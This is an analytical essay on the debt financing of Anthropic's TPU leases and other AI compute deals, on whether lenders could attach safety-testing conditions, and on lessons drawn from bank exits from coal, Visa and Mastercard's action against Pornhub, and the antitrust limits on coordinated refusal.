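The banks that financed Oracle's sites were two contracts away from OpenAI. The investors who financed Google's TPUs for Anthropic in June 2026 are closer to Anthropic, because the company they lend to leases the chips directly to it. The investors could therefore have put a safety condition into a contract that Anthropic signs. Nothing public suggests that they did. However, Anthropic must keep paying rent if it stops training, and under a related agreement it pays more interest if its revenue falls short of expectations.

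### How the money reaches the chips

Apollo, an investment firm that manages about $1 trillion, led the lending with Blackstone and several banks. Apollo (2026) announced the deal as a $35 billion transaction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts the debt at $34.5 billion. It pays for more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, in four steps:

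1. Anthropic commits to lease the systems for five years.
2. A special purpose vehicle borrows from the investors and buys the racks of chips as they arrive.
3. Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle, which uses it to pay interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the racks, and Broadcom covers part of any remaining loss.

The lenders pay roughly $2.2 billion at a time, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Epoch AI expected them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Staging the payments keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment that lenders could seize. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that the vehicle also has about $800 million of equity, which absorbs losses before any lender does. Apollo holds that equity and some of the senior debt, so it has an unusually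 large say in the arrangement.

The debt comes in three tranches, or slices, with different rights to repayment:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Place in the queue | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Senior | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Senior | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | Junior, after A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Suppose the vehicle still owes $20 billion to the A investors and $4 billion to the B investors, and the racks sell for $12 billion. The A investors get all $12 billion, Broadcom pays them the remaining $8 billion, and the B investors get nothing from the sale. Broadcom could owe at most $29 billion, according to its quarterly report.

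No filing includes an estimate of the resale value of used TPUs. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA, quoted in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, thinks they would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. That makes Broadcom's promise more valuable to the lenders.

### What Broadcom's support is worth

The A2 investors accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B investors do. On $24 billion, the difference is

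$24 billion × 0.0275 = $660 million a year

Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support because A2 investors are also repaid before B investors, so some of the discount would exist without Broadcom. The annual saving shrinks as the vehicle repays its debt. With equal monthly payments over five years, the total saving would be at most about $1.8 billion.

This bound assumes that Anthropic could have raised the other $24 billion at 8.5% without Broadcom. Investors lent only $4.5 billion on those terms, and nobody knows how much more they would have lent. If they would have lent very little more, Anthropic needed Broadcom's support to get most of these chips, and that support was worth far more than a lower interest rate.

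If Anthropic had that alternative, Broadcom had only modest power to set conditions. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which means it takes in $660 million in less than four days. Broadcom could probably have made Anthropic pay for an outside audit costing a few million dollars. If it had demanded the right to delay a major model by a month, Anthropic might have preferred the higher interest rate.

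Suppliers that provide backstops have used their position to acquire shares and sell chips. Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, a data-centre developer, for supporting one of its leases. Gianluca Bacchiocchi, a lawyer quoted in Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure*, thinks such support may also encourage smaller cloud companies to use Google's chips. Anthropic says the money from its listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funders, which suggests supplier finance had limited that freedom.

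Broadcom has some reason to care about safety. If a serious accident led governments to shut down Claude, Anthropic might default and leave Broadcom to cover the debt, a position rather like an insurer's. But Broadcom would also lose money if Anthropic stopped selling Claude as a precaution. It has told investors that Anthropic's use of the computing capacity depends on its "continued commercial success". Broadcom also competes with Nvidia, which supports financing for some of its customers. A developer that disliked any safety conditions Broadcom set could buy more Nvidia chips instead.

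The backstop also gives senior lenders less reason to watch Anthropic, since they can look to Broadcom for repayment. The B investors depend most on Anthropic's conduct, but they provided only 13% of the debt.

### Where a safety condition could go

Lenders in this market already impose detailed conditions. Clifford Chance describes financings for rented AI chips in which lenders receive live performance data and can stop funding or demand early repayment if service deteriorates. These lenders want to know whether the equipment works and the customer pays. Lenders could use the same contractual tools to impose safety conditions in four places.

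Before paying each $2.2 billion instalment, the lenders could require Anthropic to show that an independent laboratory had tested its newest model. Without that proof, the next racks would be delayed, but those already running would stay on. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an Amazon credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic is therefore familiar with staged conditions, although that one depends on Amazon's performance.

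This would be a proportionate penalty, but it would be available only until the final instalment. It would also hurt Broadcom, which would have equipment ready for a buyer without the money to pay for it. The lenders could hardly add it to the June deal now. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors, describes the money as "committed, certain capital", which is what a chip supplier wants before it starts production.

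A reporting covenant would require Anthropic to send lenders its safety test results and reports of serious incidents. This would cost little, and a false report would breach the contract. The lenders would need outside experts to interpret the reports, and strict confidentiality to keep them from Anthropic's competitors. People outside the company would then learn about problems, though a lender might respond only by asking whether the rent would still be paid.

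An event of default would be much harsher. Default is the only way either side can end Anthropic's Broadcom-related leases, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could make a substantial part of Anthropic's lease obligations due immediately. If a failed safety test counted as such a default, enforcing it could cause the insolvency the lenders fear, and Broadcom might owe them billions. The lenders would almost certainly waive the breach or give Anthropic time to fix it, so a smaller penalty would be more believable.

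The fourth option is an interest rate that depends on an outside safety audit. The rate on a sustainability-linked loan already changes according to whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets. The Dutch company Philips arranged an early one in 2017, linked to an outside firm's sustainability rating.

The evidence from that market is discouraging. The rate usually changes by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. A change of 0.05 points on $34.5 billion would cost Anthropic $17 million a year, or a little over two hours of its third-quarter revenue. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told lenders in 2023 that it had found weak incentives, unambitious targets and possible conflicts of interest. Larger penalties exist in the related bond market, but the prospect of paying 0.25 points more was not enough to make the Italian energy company Enel meet its emissions target for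 2023, and the interest on the affected bonds rose.

A bigger penalty might work, and Anthropic has already accepted one tied to revenue. Under the March 2026 agreement that lets it pay rent with notes issued to Broadcom, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. That increase of 4 percentage points is 16 times Enel's penalty and would cost $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion of notes. Suppliers can evidently tie a developer's interest rate to its performance when the outcome matters to them.

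A loan tied to safety would need a named auditor and a test that both sides accept before signing. Because lenders would earn extra interest whenever Anthropic failed the test, the contract would also have to avoid rewarding them for unsafe models. It could send the extra interest to a safety research fund instead.

The announcements, filings and press coverage of Anthropic's chip loans describe no safety condition of these kinds, and no other AI loan is publicly known to contain one. Loan agreements are mostly private, so an unpublished condition may exist. But an unpublished condition would have little influence on other developers, because they would not know about it.

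The next financing is a better opportunity to require outside testing than the last one. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to fund more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. If the three companies made testing a standard term for every customer, neither developer could avoid it by pointing to the other's easier contract. They would have to add the term before agreeing the next lease, because such contracts are much harder to change after signing, according to Clifford Chance.

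### What a pause would cost

The rent falls due whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. The exact payments are not public, but a rough estimate is possible. If US Treasury yields are 4%, the average interest rate across the three tranches is about 6% a year, or 0.5% a month. If the rent repays the whole debt in 60 equal monthly payments, each payment is

$34.5 billion × 0.005 ÷ (1 − 1.005⁻⁶⁰) ≈ $667 million

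Six months' rent on the complete system would therefore be about $4 billion. Anthropic would owe this whether or not it paused, but a pause would reduce what it got for the money.

Whether it could afford a pause depends on what it stops. It could stop training new models but keep selling the existing ones, or withdraw the models from customers. The table applies each pause to Tom's Hardware's figures for the first half of 2026 and assumes that the compute bill stays the same:

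| Six months, $bn | No pause | Training paused | Sales paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 | 16.29 | 0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | 8.95 | 8.95 |
| Left for other costs | 7.34 | 7.34 | −8.95 |

Pausing training costs nothing extra at first and could even increase revenue, since Anthropic has been short of computing for its customers. Every dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7. If it moved a tenth of its training and research capacity to serving customers, and that capacity earned revenue at the same rate, it would gain about $4 billion over six months. That estimate is probably too high, because the most eager customers already have access, but it suggests that fixed rent alone would not prevent a pause of a few months.

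A pause would hurt Anthropic later, as rivals released better models and customers switched to them. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes partly to strong competition and to Claude models that users disliked. That is still fast growth, but the slowdown suggests that customers notice quickly when another developer moves ahead. Investors who expected several more years of rapid growth to cover the rent would also become nervous during a long pause, even if Anthropic never missed a payment.

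Pausing sales is far more expensive. Anthropic would have to pay almost $9 billion for six months of computing, plus salaries and other costs, without any revenue. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit lines at the end of September 2026, so it could survive a six-month pause. But by 2027 it will owe suppliers much more, and a long pause could trigger the penalties in Broadcom's notes. The interest rate would then rise, and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so $42 billion of notes would buy shares worth about $49 billion.

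These contracts are therefore less of an obstacle to a rule against training more dangerous models than to a rule that makes developers withdraw a dangerous model already on sale. Lenders would have little immediate reason to fight the first rule, because they would still receive rent, but they would have good reason to fight the second. In either case, a law could reduce the pressure by suspending rent during an officially ordered pause, but somebody would have to bear the loss, and lenders would charge for that risk in advance unless they were compensated.

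### Google, Nvidia and the second Broadcom deal

Google uses a similar structure for data centres. At five sites, project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent this capacity and supply it to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Investors charged that much even with Google's support, probably because construction could run late and the support has limits. A safety condition would be harder to impose here than in the TPU lease, because the project companies rent to Fluidstack rather than directly to Anthropic.

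Broadcom also supports the $63 billion equipment financing of October 2026. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will cover the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion, with junior lenders taking losses first.

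Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under this second arrangement. Together with the first, that brings its maximum exposure to $72 billion, though the two may not peak at the same time. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom financially strong but has warned that several such deals in quick succession would increase its risk. A cautious guarantor might respond by asking for more control over Anthropic or declining the next deal.

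Nvidia has preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that aim to attract more than $500 billion of outside money, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites the research firm IO Fund. Nvidia may choose to backstop up to $125 billion, at most a quarter of the total. Broadcom's maximum backstop covers 84% of the debt in its first deal and 68% of the financing in its second. If lenders accept so much less support from Nvidia, it will be partly because its chips have more potential buyers after a default.

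Apollo and Blackstone are part of both Broadcom's first deal and Nvidia's plan. If the two firms agreed on a common safety term, a developer could not avoid it just by switching from TPUs to Nvidia's chips. The developer could still borrow from the other lenders, and competition authorities might object to rival lenders agreeing on terms. But together these firms can reach more of the market than any single chip supplier can.

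IO Fund also cites an IMF count of 14 circular financing arrangements among lenders, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and AI customers. The count suggests that Broadcom's position is common, but gives little indication of how large or dangerous the arrangements are. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, says supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

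The BIS economists' term "shadow borrowing" only partly fits the TPU deal. The vehicle holds the debt, but accounting rules generally require a tenant to report a liability for a five-year lease. Outsiders can see that Anthropic owes rent, but they cannot easily tell who bears the loss if it stops paying. Cape Fear Advisors had to combine several companies' filings to find out, and Broadcom identifies Anthropic only as "a customer" in its quarterly report. Regulators who wanted safety conditions in such deals would first need a way to find the deals and read the contracts.

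### Will developers run short of money?

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's financing that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for chips and data centres in a programme Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Financing since the study supports this conclusion. Anthropic secured the $63 billion deal and sold more than $80 billion of shares. According to Morgan Stanley data cited by IO Fund, AI-related debt issuance reached $466 billion by September 2026, compared with $101 billion in the same period of 2025.

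The TPU deal does less than Epoch AI suggests to show that lenders would bet on a fairly small company. Epoch AI says that lenders committed much of the $50 billion before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply. But the TPU debt makes up 69% of that total, and Broadcom was still discussing the financing with potential partners in April. By May, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, so the lenders who signed in June were betting on a much larger business, and most of them also had Broadcom's promise.

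Extending the arrangement to 20 gigawatts would be difficult. At the first deal's price of $34.5 billion for a little over 1 gigawatt, the platform would need up to $690 billion. If Broadcom supported the same share of the debt, its maximum exposure would approach $580 billion. Its actual exposure would be lower, because early tenants would be repaying their debts while later ones borrowed, but Broadcom still could not plausibly support every deal as generously as the first. Lenders would have to accept more risk, as they already have in the second deal, or developers would have to pay more of the cost themselves.

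Borrowing has already become expensive for weaker companies. Oracle's lenders have been struggling to sell their loans, and CoreWeave spent $640 million on interest in the second quarter of 2026, about a quarter of its revenue. Some of CoreWeave's debt carries rates above 10%. Well before 2028, a developer without Anthropic's cash or sales could also find it hard or expensive to borrow.

Epoch AI is therefore probably right about Anthropic in the near term, though its case depends on continued revenue growth and on suppliers with strong balance sheets. Lenders are poorly placed to demand safety tests now, because so many investors want to finance Anthropic's chips that it can replace a lender that insists on one. Lenders would have more bargaining power in a downturn, but Anthropic would then need revenue more urgently, so withdrawing a model would do it the most financial harm.

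## Coal lending and card payments: financial pressure in other industries

No AI developer is publicly known to have lost a loan or an investor over safety, so evidence of what withholding finance would achieve has to come from other industries. After 2015 many banks cut their lending to coal companies, and the companies that depended on those banks borrowed less and closed power plants sooner. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the pornography site Pornhub, which took down most of its videos within four days.

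### How banks left coal

The most detailed measurements come from *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024), which covers 126 statements in which 82 banks limited their coal business between 2014 and 2021. Before adopting these policies, the banks had provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt.

Few banks stopped lending for coal altogether, so Green and Vallee drew up a list of possible deals, such as a loan for a new power station or a mine expansion, and measured a policy's strength as the share of those deals it forbids. At its strictest, the Japanese bank MUFG's policy scores 0.14, because it rules out little beyond new coal power stations and one type of mining. The British bank Barclays scores 0.93. From 2020 it refused to finance companies that earn more than half their revenue from coal, and the limit falls to 30% in 2025 and 10% in 2030.

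A company's exposure is the average strength of its lenders' policies, weighted by how much each lender had provided between 2009 and 2013:

exposure = sum of (bank's share of past financing × strength of its policy)

If a company raised 60% of its money through Barclays and 40% through MUFG, its exposure when the policies were at their strictest would be 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 0.61. The funding shares date from before the policies existed, so companies could not have chosen their banks with the policies in mind. Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country to separate the effects of the banks' policies from those of national climate rules and changes across the coal industry.

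The table gives the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the typical difference between one company and the average.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Debt issued in a year | 20% lower |
| Chance of issuing any debt in a year | 3.2 percentage points lower |
| Chance that a coal power plant closes in a given year, after 2015 | 41% higher |

The 41% is a relative increase. If 20 plants in 1,000 would otherwise close in a year, about 28 would close. The estimates also shrank as the work progressed. In their September 2024 slides, Green and Vallee estimated that borrowing fell by about 15%, and the estimate of total emissions avoided fell from one gigaton in the draft to 0.62 gigatons in the published article.

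In any given year, the same coal company borrowed less from its strict banks than from its lenient ones, which is difficult to explain by the company's own need for money. The strict lenders' policies also did not follow earlier falls in their coal customers' borrowing. Both findings make it less likely that companies with strict lenders borrowed less simply because they were already in decline.

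The slides show how far other banks filled the gap for CONSOL Energy, an American coal company with a $400 million credit line from 14 banks. When the credit line came up for renewal, nine of the banks left, including Citibank, JPMorgan and Bank of America, and took about $280 million with them. Five new banks joined and four of the old ones increased their share, which replaced about $140 million, half of what CONSOL had lost, and left it with $260 million. Across the whole sample, lenders outside banking seem to have provided slightly more money, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

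Other studies found much weaker effects. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) examined earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal, a destructive form of coal mining, and found no meaningful change in average lending or mining. The banks did not follow their own policies, and the researchers suspect they announced them to improve their image. Green and Vallee also cite research on Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed some banks to drop certain customers. Too few banks took part, and the customers replaced all the credit they had lost. Jamet and Bousquet add that the coal policies of 111 international banks were mostly partial and tended to follow the energy policies of their home countries. Banks may therefore be better at reinforcing a government's policy than at making up for its absence.

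### Why selling shares does much less

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about shareholders. When an ethical fund sells its shares in a coal company, the company loses no cash, and the votes pass to an owner who probably cares less about emissions.

The sale can still hurt the company by raising its cost of capital, the return that investors require. If the share price has to fall to attract a buyer, the company will raise less from any new shares it issues, and some projects will no longer be worth building. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that ethical selling at current levels raises the required return by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points.

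A share expected to pay $10 a year forever is worth $100 to investors who require a 10% return. If they instead require 10.0044%, its price falls to $99.96. A $100 million project would then have to earn $10,004,400 a year instead of $10 million, and no company would cancel a project over the extra $4,400.

The effect is so small because it depends on three numbers in their paper: the share of money that boycotts, the share of companies it targets, and how closely the targeted shares move with the rest of the market. A simple textbook model shows how they combine:

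extra return ≈ *m* × *d* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

Here *m* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, *d* is the targeted share of the market, *ρ* is the correlation between targeted and other shares, and *s* is the share of money that boycotts. If 2% of investors leave, the rest must each hold about 2% more of the targeted shares, and the last part of the formula represents this increase. They have little reason to object, because shares that rise and fall with the rest of the market add little new risk.

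Berk and van Binsbergen put *s* at just under 2% and *d* at about a quarter. With 6% for *m* and 0.93 for *ρ*, both chosen here for illustration, the model comes close to their estimate:

| Share of money that boycotts | Extra return required, basis points | Extra yearly earnings needed on a $100m project |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | $4,100 |
| 20% | 5 | $51,000 |
| 50% | 20 | $203,000 |
| 80% | 81 | $811,000 |

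A company's cost of capital rises slowly at first and then steeply as more investors boycott it, which fits the researchers' conclusion that a boycott would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports that they calculate an effect of only 8 basis points even with a trade group's much higher estimate of how much money follows ethical rules. Real share prices support the model, since they barely moved when companies entered or left a large ethical share index.

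Berk and van Binsbergen would rather ethical investors buy shares and vote them. That would not work at Anthropic either, because the founders can outvote everyone else.

### Why a bank loan is harder to replace

The two results are compatible because losing a shareholder affects a company differently from losing a bank loan. A bank that refuses a loan withholds money from the company itself, and it can do so whenever the company needs to replace an old loan.

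Coal companies can replace shareholders more easily than banks. A bank that has lent to a company for a decade knows its managers, its mines and its record of paying on time. A new bank has to learn all this, and may wonder why the old one left. Many banks also lend only in certain regions or up to a certain size. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a coal share in seconds without knowing much about coal. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund profitable projects changes little because other investors step in. That is largely true of shares, but CONSOL's new banks replaced only half of the lending it had lost.

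The coal results suggest that refusal works when the target needs a lot of outside money and most of its usual lenders refuse under precise policies that outsiders can check. AI data centres meet the first condition but are much less likely to meet the second. Banks gave up little by refusing coal, because it was a tiny part of most banks' lending and American coal shares fell by more than 90% between 2011 and 2017. AI is one of their fastest-growing markets. AI borrowers also have other sources of money, and when lenders balked at Oracle as a tenant, the builder found another one.

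The coal policies most affected small companies and companies with no other business. A similar refusal in AI would presumably hurt a young developer with one product far more than Google or Anthropic. That might slow new entrants but would not affect the most capable models.

The design of Barclays' policy is still a useful model. Barclays set a measurable limit, announced years ahead how the limit would tighten, and let companies keep their loans if they changed their business. A bank could publish a similar schedule of outside tests for AI developers, which would give them more warning than a covenant negotiated privately for one loan. Green and Vallee's data end in 2021, before the political reaction against coal policies, so it is less clear whether the policies' effects lasted.

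### Visa, Mastercard and Pornhub

Pornhub let anyone upload videos, and some of them showed rape or the sexual abuse of children. Campaigners had asked the card networks for months to stop serving the site, and Visa had replied that staying neutral under the law was vital for commerce. PayPal had stopped working with Pornhub's parent company, MindGeek, in November 2019, but no comparable action followed. Events moved quickly after the New York Times published Nicholas Kristof's column about the site's victims in December 2020.

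| Date in December 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 | Pornhub bans uploads by unverified users |
| Thursday 10 | Mastercard ends its service to Pornhub, and Visa suspends its own |
| Sunday 13 | Pornhub still shows about 13.5 million videos |
| Monday 14 | About 2.9 million remain |

The last two figures, from BuzzFeed News, mean that Pornhub removed about 79% of its videos. It took down everything that unverified users had uploaded, lawful or not. According to the Associated Press's *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020), Mastercard said its own investigation had confirmed unlawful content, whereas Visa acted before finishing its investigation.

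Vice reported that Pornhub changed its upload rules two days before the card networks withdrew, so the newspaper column had some effect without them. But the new rules applied to future uploads, and Pornhub removed the existing videos only after the networks withdrew.

One of the victims, Serena Fleites, later sued Visa for serving MindGeek. Judge Cormac Carney rejected the argument that Visa had no control over the site, writing that "Visa quite literally did force MindGeek to operate differently" (US District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss*, 2022). Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he had to treat her allegations as true, including a claim by former employees that MindGeek constantly worried about losing Visa.

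Visa later eased its pressure, restoring service for MindGeek's paid sites and for advertising on all its sites. Advertising brought in more than half of MindGeek's revenue, according to the lawsuit. Visa and Mastercard then cut off the advertising business in 2022, Payments Dive reports. In July 2026 another judge dismissed the claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek but ruled that it must still face claims that it profited from trafficking. A supplier that could have refused service and did not may therefore be liable for its customer's conduct, which gives it a reason to refuse sooner.

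### Two networks and hundreds of lenders

MindGeek needed Visa and Mastercard because most of its customers had no other convenient way to pay. A small card network would not have helped, since a card is useful only if many buyers carry it. Lending is different because borrowers can use money from a small lender just as well as money from a large one.

In the same lawsuit, Fleites also sued Colbeck, an investment firm that had arranged loans for MindGeek in 2011 and 2013. She alleged that it charged more than 20% interest on fully secured loans because MindGeek had few other sources of money. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) dismissed the claims against Colbeck. If she was right about the interest, other lenders' reluctance made borrowing expensive for MindGeek but not impossible. Card payments were different,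 because there was no third card network of the same size that MindGeek could pay extra to use.

The number of lenders matters even when most of them want to refuse. If each of two card networks is 50% likely to refuse a customer, and they decide independently, the chance that both refuse is 25%. If 20 lenders each have a 90% chance of refusing, also independently, the chance that all of them refuse is only about 12%. Real companies' decisions are not independent, because they watch each other, as the networks evidently did when they acted on the same day. A large loan also usually needs more than one lender. Still, the customer can bargain as long as some company is willing to serve it.

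In the AI supply chain, TSMC and ASML are closer to Visa's position than any lender is. But MindGeek's business was negligible to Visa, while TSMC would lose some of its best business by refusing to make chips for frontier developers. The card networks also had an easier decision, because videos of child abuse are illegal and a reporter could find them, whereas nobody has an equally clear test for whether an AI model is dangerous.

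### Who decides what a payment company may forbid?

Pornhub called the card networks' decision "crushing for the hundreds of thousands of models who rely on our platform". It had an interest in saying so, but performers who had broken no law did lose income. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that sex workers had previously complained of banks closing their accounts after learning about their work. They had no hearing and no public body to appeal to.

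Carney wrote that Visa seemed to draw "informal boundaries of what types of content are fair game for profit". He meant this as a reason to hold Visa responsible, but critics object to Visa drawing such boundaries. Voters cannot remove Visa's managers, and the managers need not publish their reasons or treat similar customers alike. They changed their minds within days of a newspaper column, and another column might persuade them to cut off a lawful business just because it is unpopular.

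Defenders of the card networks can reply that victims had asked Pornhub for years to take down videos of them, with little success, and that the networks achieved in days what the law had not. This reply is strong when the content is illegal, but weaker for a risky but lawful activity such as training an AI model, where a bank or card network would be making the rule as well as enforcing it. Companies could answer much of the objection by publishing their standards, acting on the findings of an outside body and allowing appeals, though they have little reason to do so.

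### The law on refusing together

A lender is usually free to turn down an AI developer, but a single refusal achieves little. Lenders would therefore want to act together, which American competition law restricts. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement not to deal with someone.

Suppose JPMorgan, Citi and Apollo agreed that none of them would finance a developer until it passed an outside safety test. Lenders may negotiate common terms for a loan they make together, but this agreement would cover every loan. A court would probably ask how much of the market they controlled and whether the developer could borrow elsewhere. If the developer had plenty of other lenders, the group would face the least legal risk, but its refusal would hardly matter. Both the legal risk and the effect on the developer would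 grow with the group's share of the market.

A good motive might not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on its members competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not make an exception because it thought competition dangerous.

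Lenders could reduce the risk by deciding separately. If an independent laboratory published its test results, each bank could choose whether to use them, much as banks adopted their own coal policies. Similar decisions do not by themselves prove that the banks agreed to act together, but emails between them might.

#### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 with support from the United Nations. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending to net zero by 2050, but each set its own targets, and they did not agree to boycott any company. Republican politicians nevertheless accused the alliance of breaking competition law. The six largest American banks left in December 2024 and January 2025, followed by others including HSBC, Barclays and UBS. The remaining members voted to end the alliance in October 2025.

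No court had found the alliance unlawful. An alliance that actually refused to lend to AI developers would have a weaker legal position, and its members would have more business to lose. It could collapse in the same way once a few large banks decided membership was not worth the trouble.

#### Texas against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street

Texas and ten other states sued the three fund managers in November 2024. The states allege that the managers bought large stakes in competing coal companies and used them, partly through climate groups, to press the companies to produce less coal, and that this raised electricity prices. The managers deny this. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

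The Texas case concerns shareholders, so it would not directly settle what lenders may do, but it would make lenders careful about asking several developers for the same thing. A lender that required one borrower to test a model would face little legal risk. Lenders or shareholders that pressed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to train more slowly would be asking competitors to cut output, which is close to what Texas alleges about coal. The same large fund managers own shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, so they could face this accusation even if they never spoke to each other.

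#### The fair banking order

In August 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It told bank regulators to look for financial companies that had denied service to customers because of the customers' political or religious beliefs, or because the company disfavoured their lawful business for political reasons. It also required regulators to stop criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer's bad name harms a bank.

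Competition law is mainly a problem for lenders that act together, but this order can affect a bank that acts alone. Training a large AI model is lawful, and officials who dislike AI safety rules could call a bank's refusal to finance it political. The bank could defend itself by showing that an accident or a lawsuit might stop the developer from repaying. Its defense would be weaker if it had refused a profitable and creditworthy developer because it thought the models too dangerous for the public. The order is addressed to regulators and does not itself oblige a bank to lend, and a later president could withdraw it, but few banks want to argue with their supervisor over one customer.

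### What a legal duty to refuse would change

American banks may not serve people or companies under US sanctions, so they must all refuse the same customers, without needing an agreement with their competitors. Congress could similarly forbid loans for very large AI training clusters unless the developer held a valid safety certificate.

Such a law would remove most of the legal problem. Each bank would be following a statute, which outranks a president's order, and no one could fairly accuse it of making a political choice. The first bank to refuse would also no longer lose business to its American competitors, since they would have to refuse too. But the law would also have to cover lenders outside banking, and it still would not cover foreign lenders or developers that need no loan.

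Informal pressure from officials is a poor substitute. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, to pursue its claim that a New York regulator had violated the First Amendment by pressing insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. A regulator who quietly told banks to avoid an outspoken AI developer could face a similar claim.

A statute would also answer much of the complaint about accountability, because elected lawmakers would set the condition and courts could review how officials applied it. But if Congress can require developers to pass a safety test, it can do so directly and fine those that ignore the requirement. Making banks enforce it would mainly help where a developer could hide its training or ignore a fine but could not build its next data centre without a loan.
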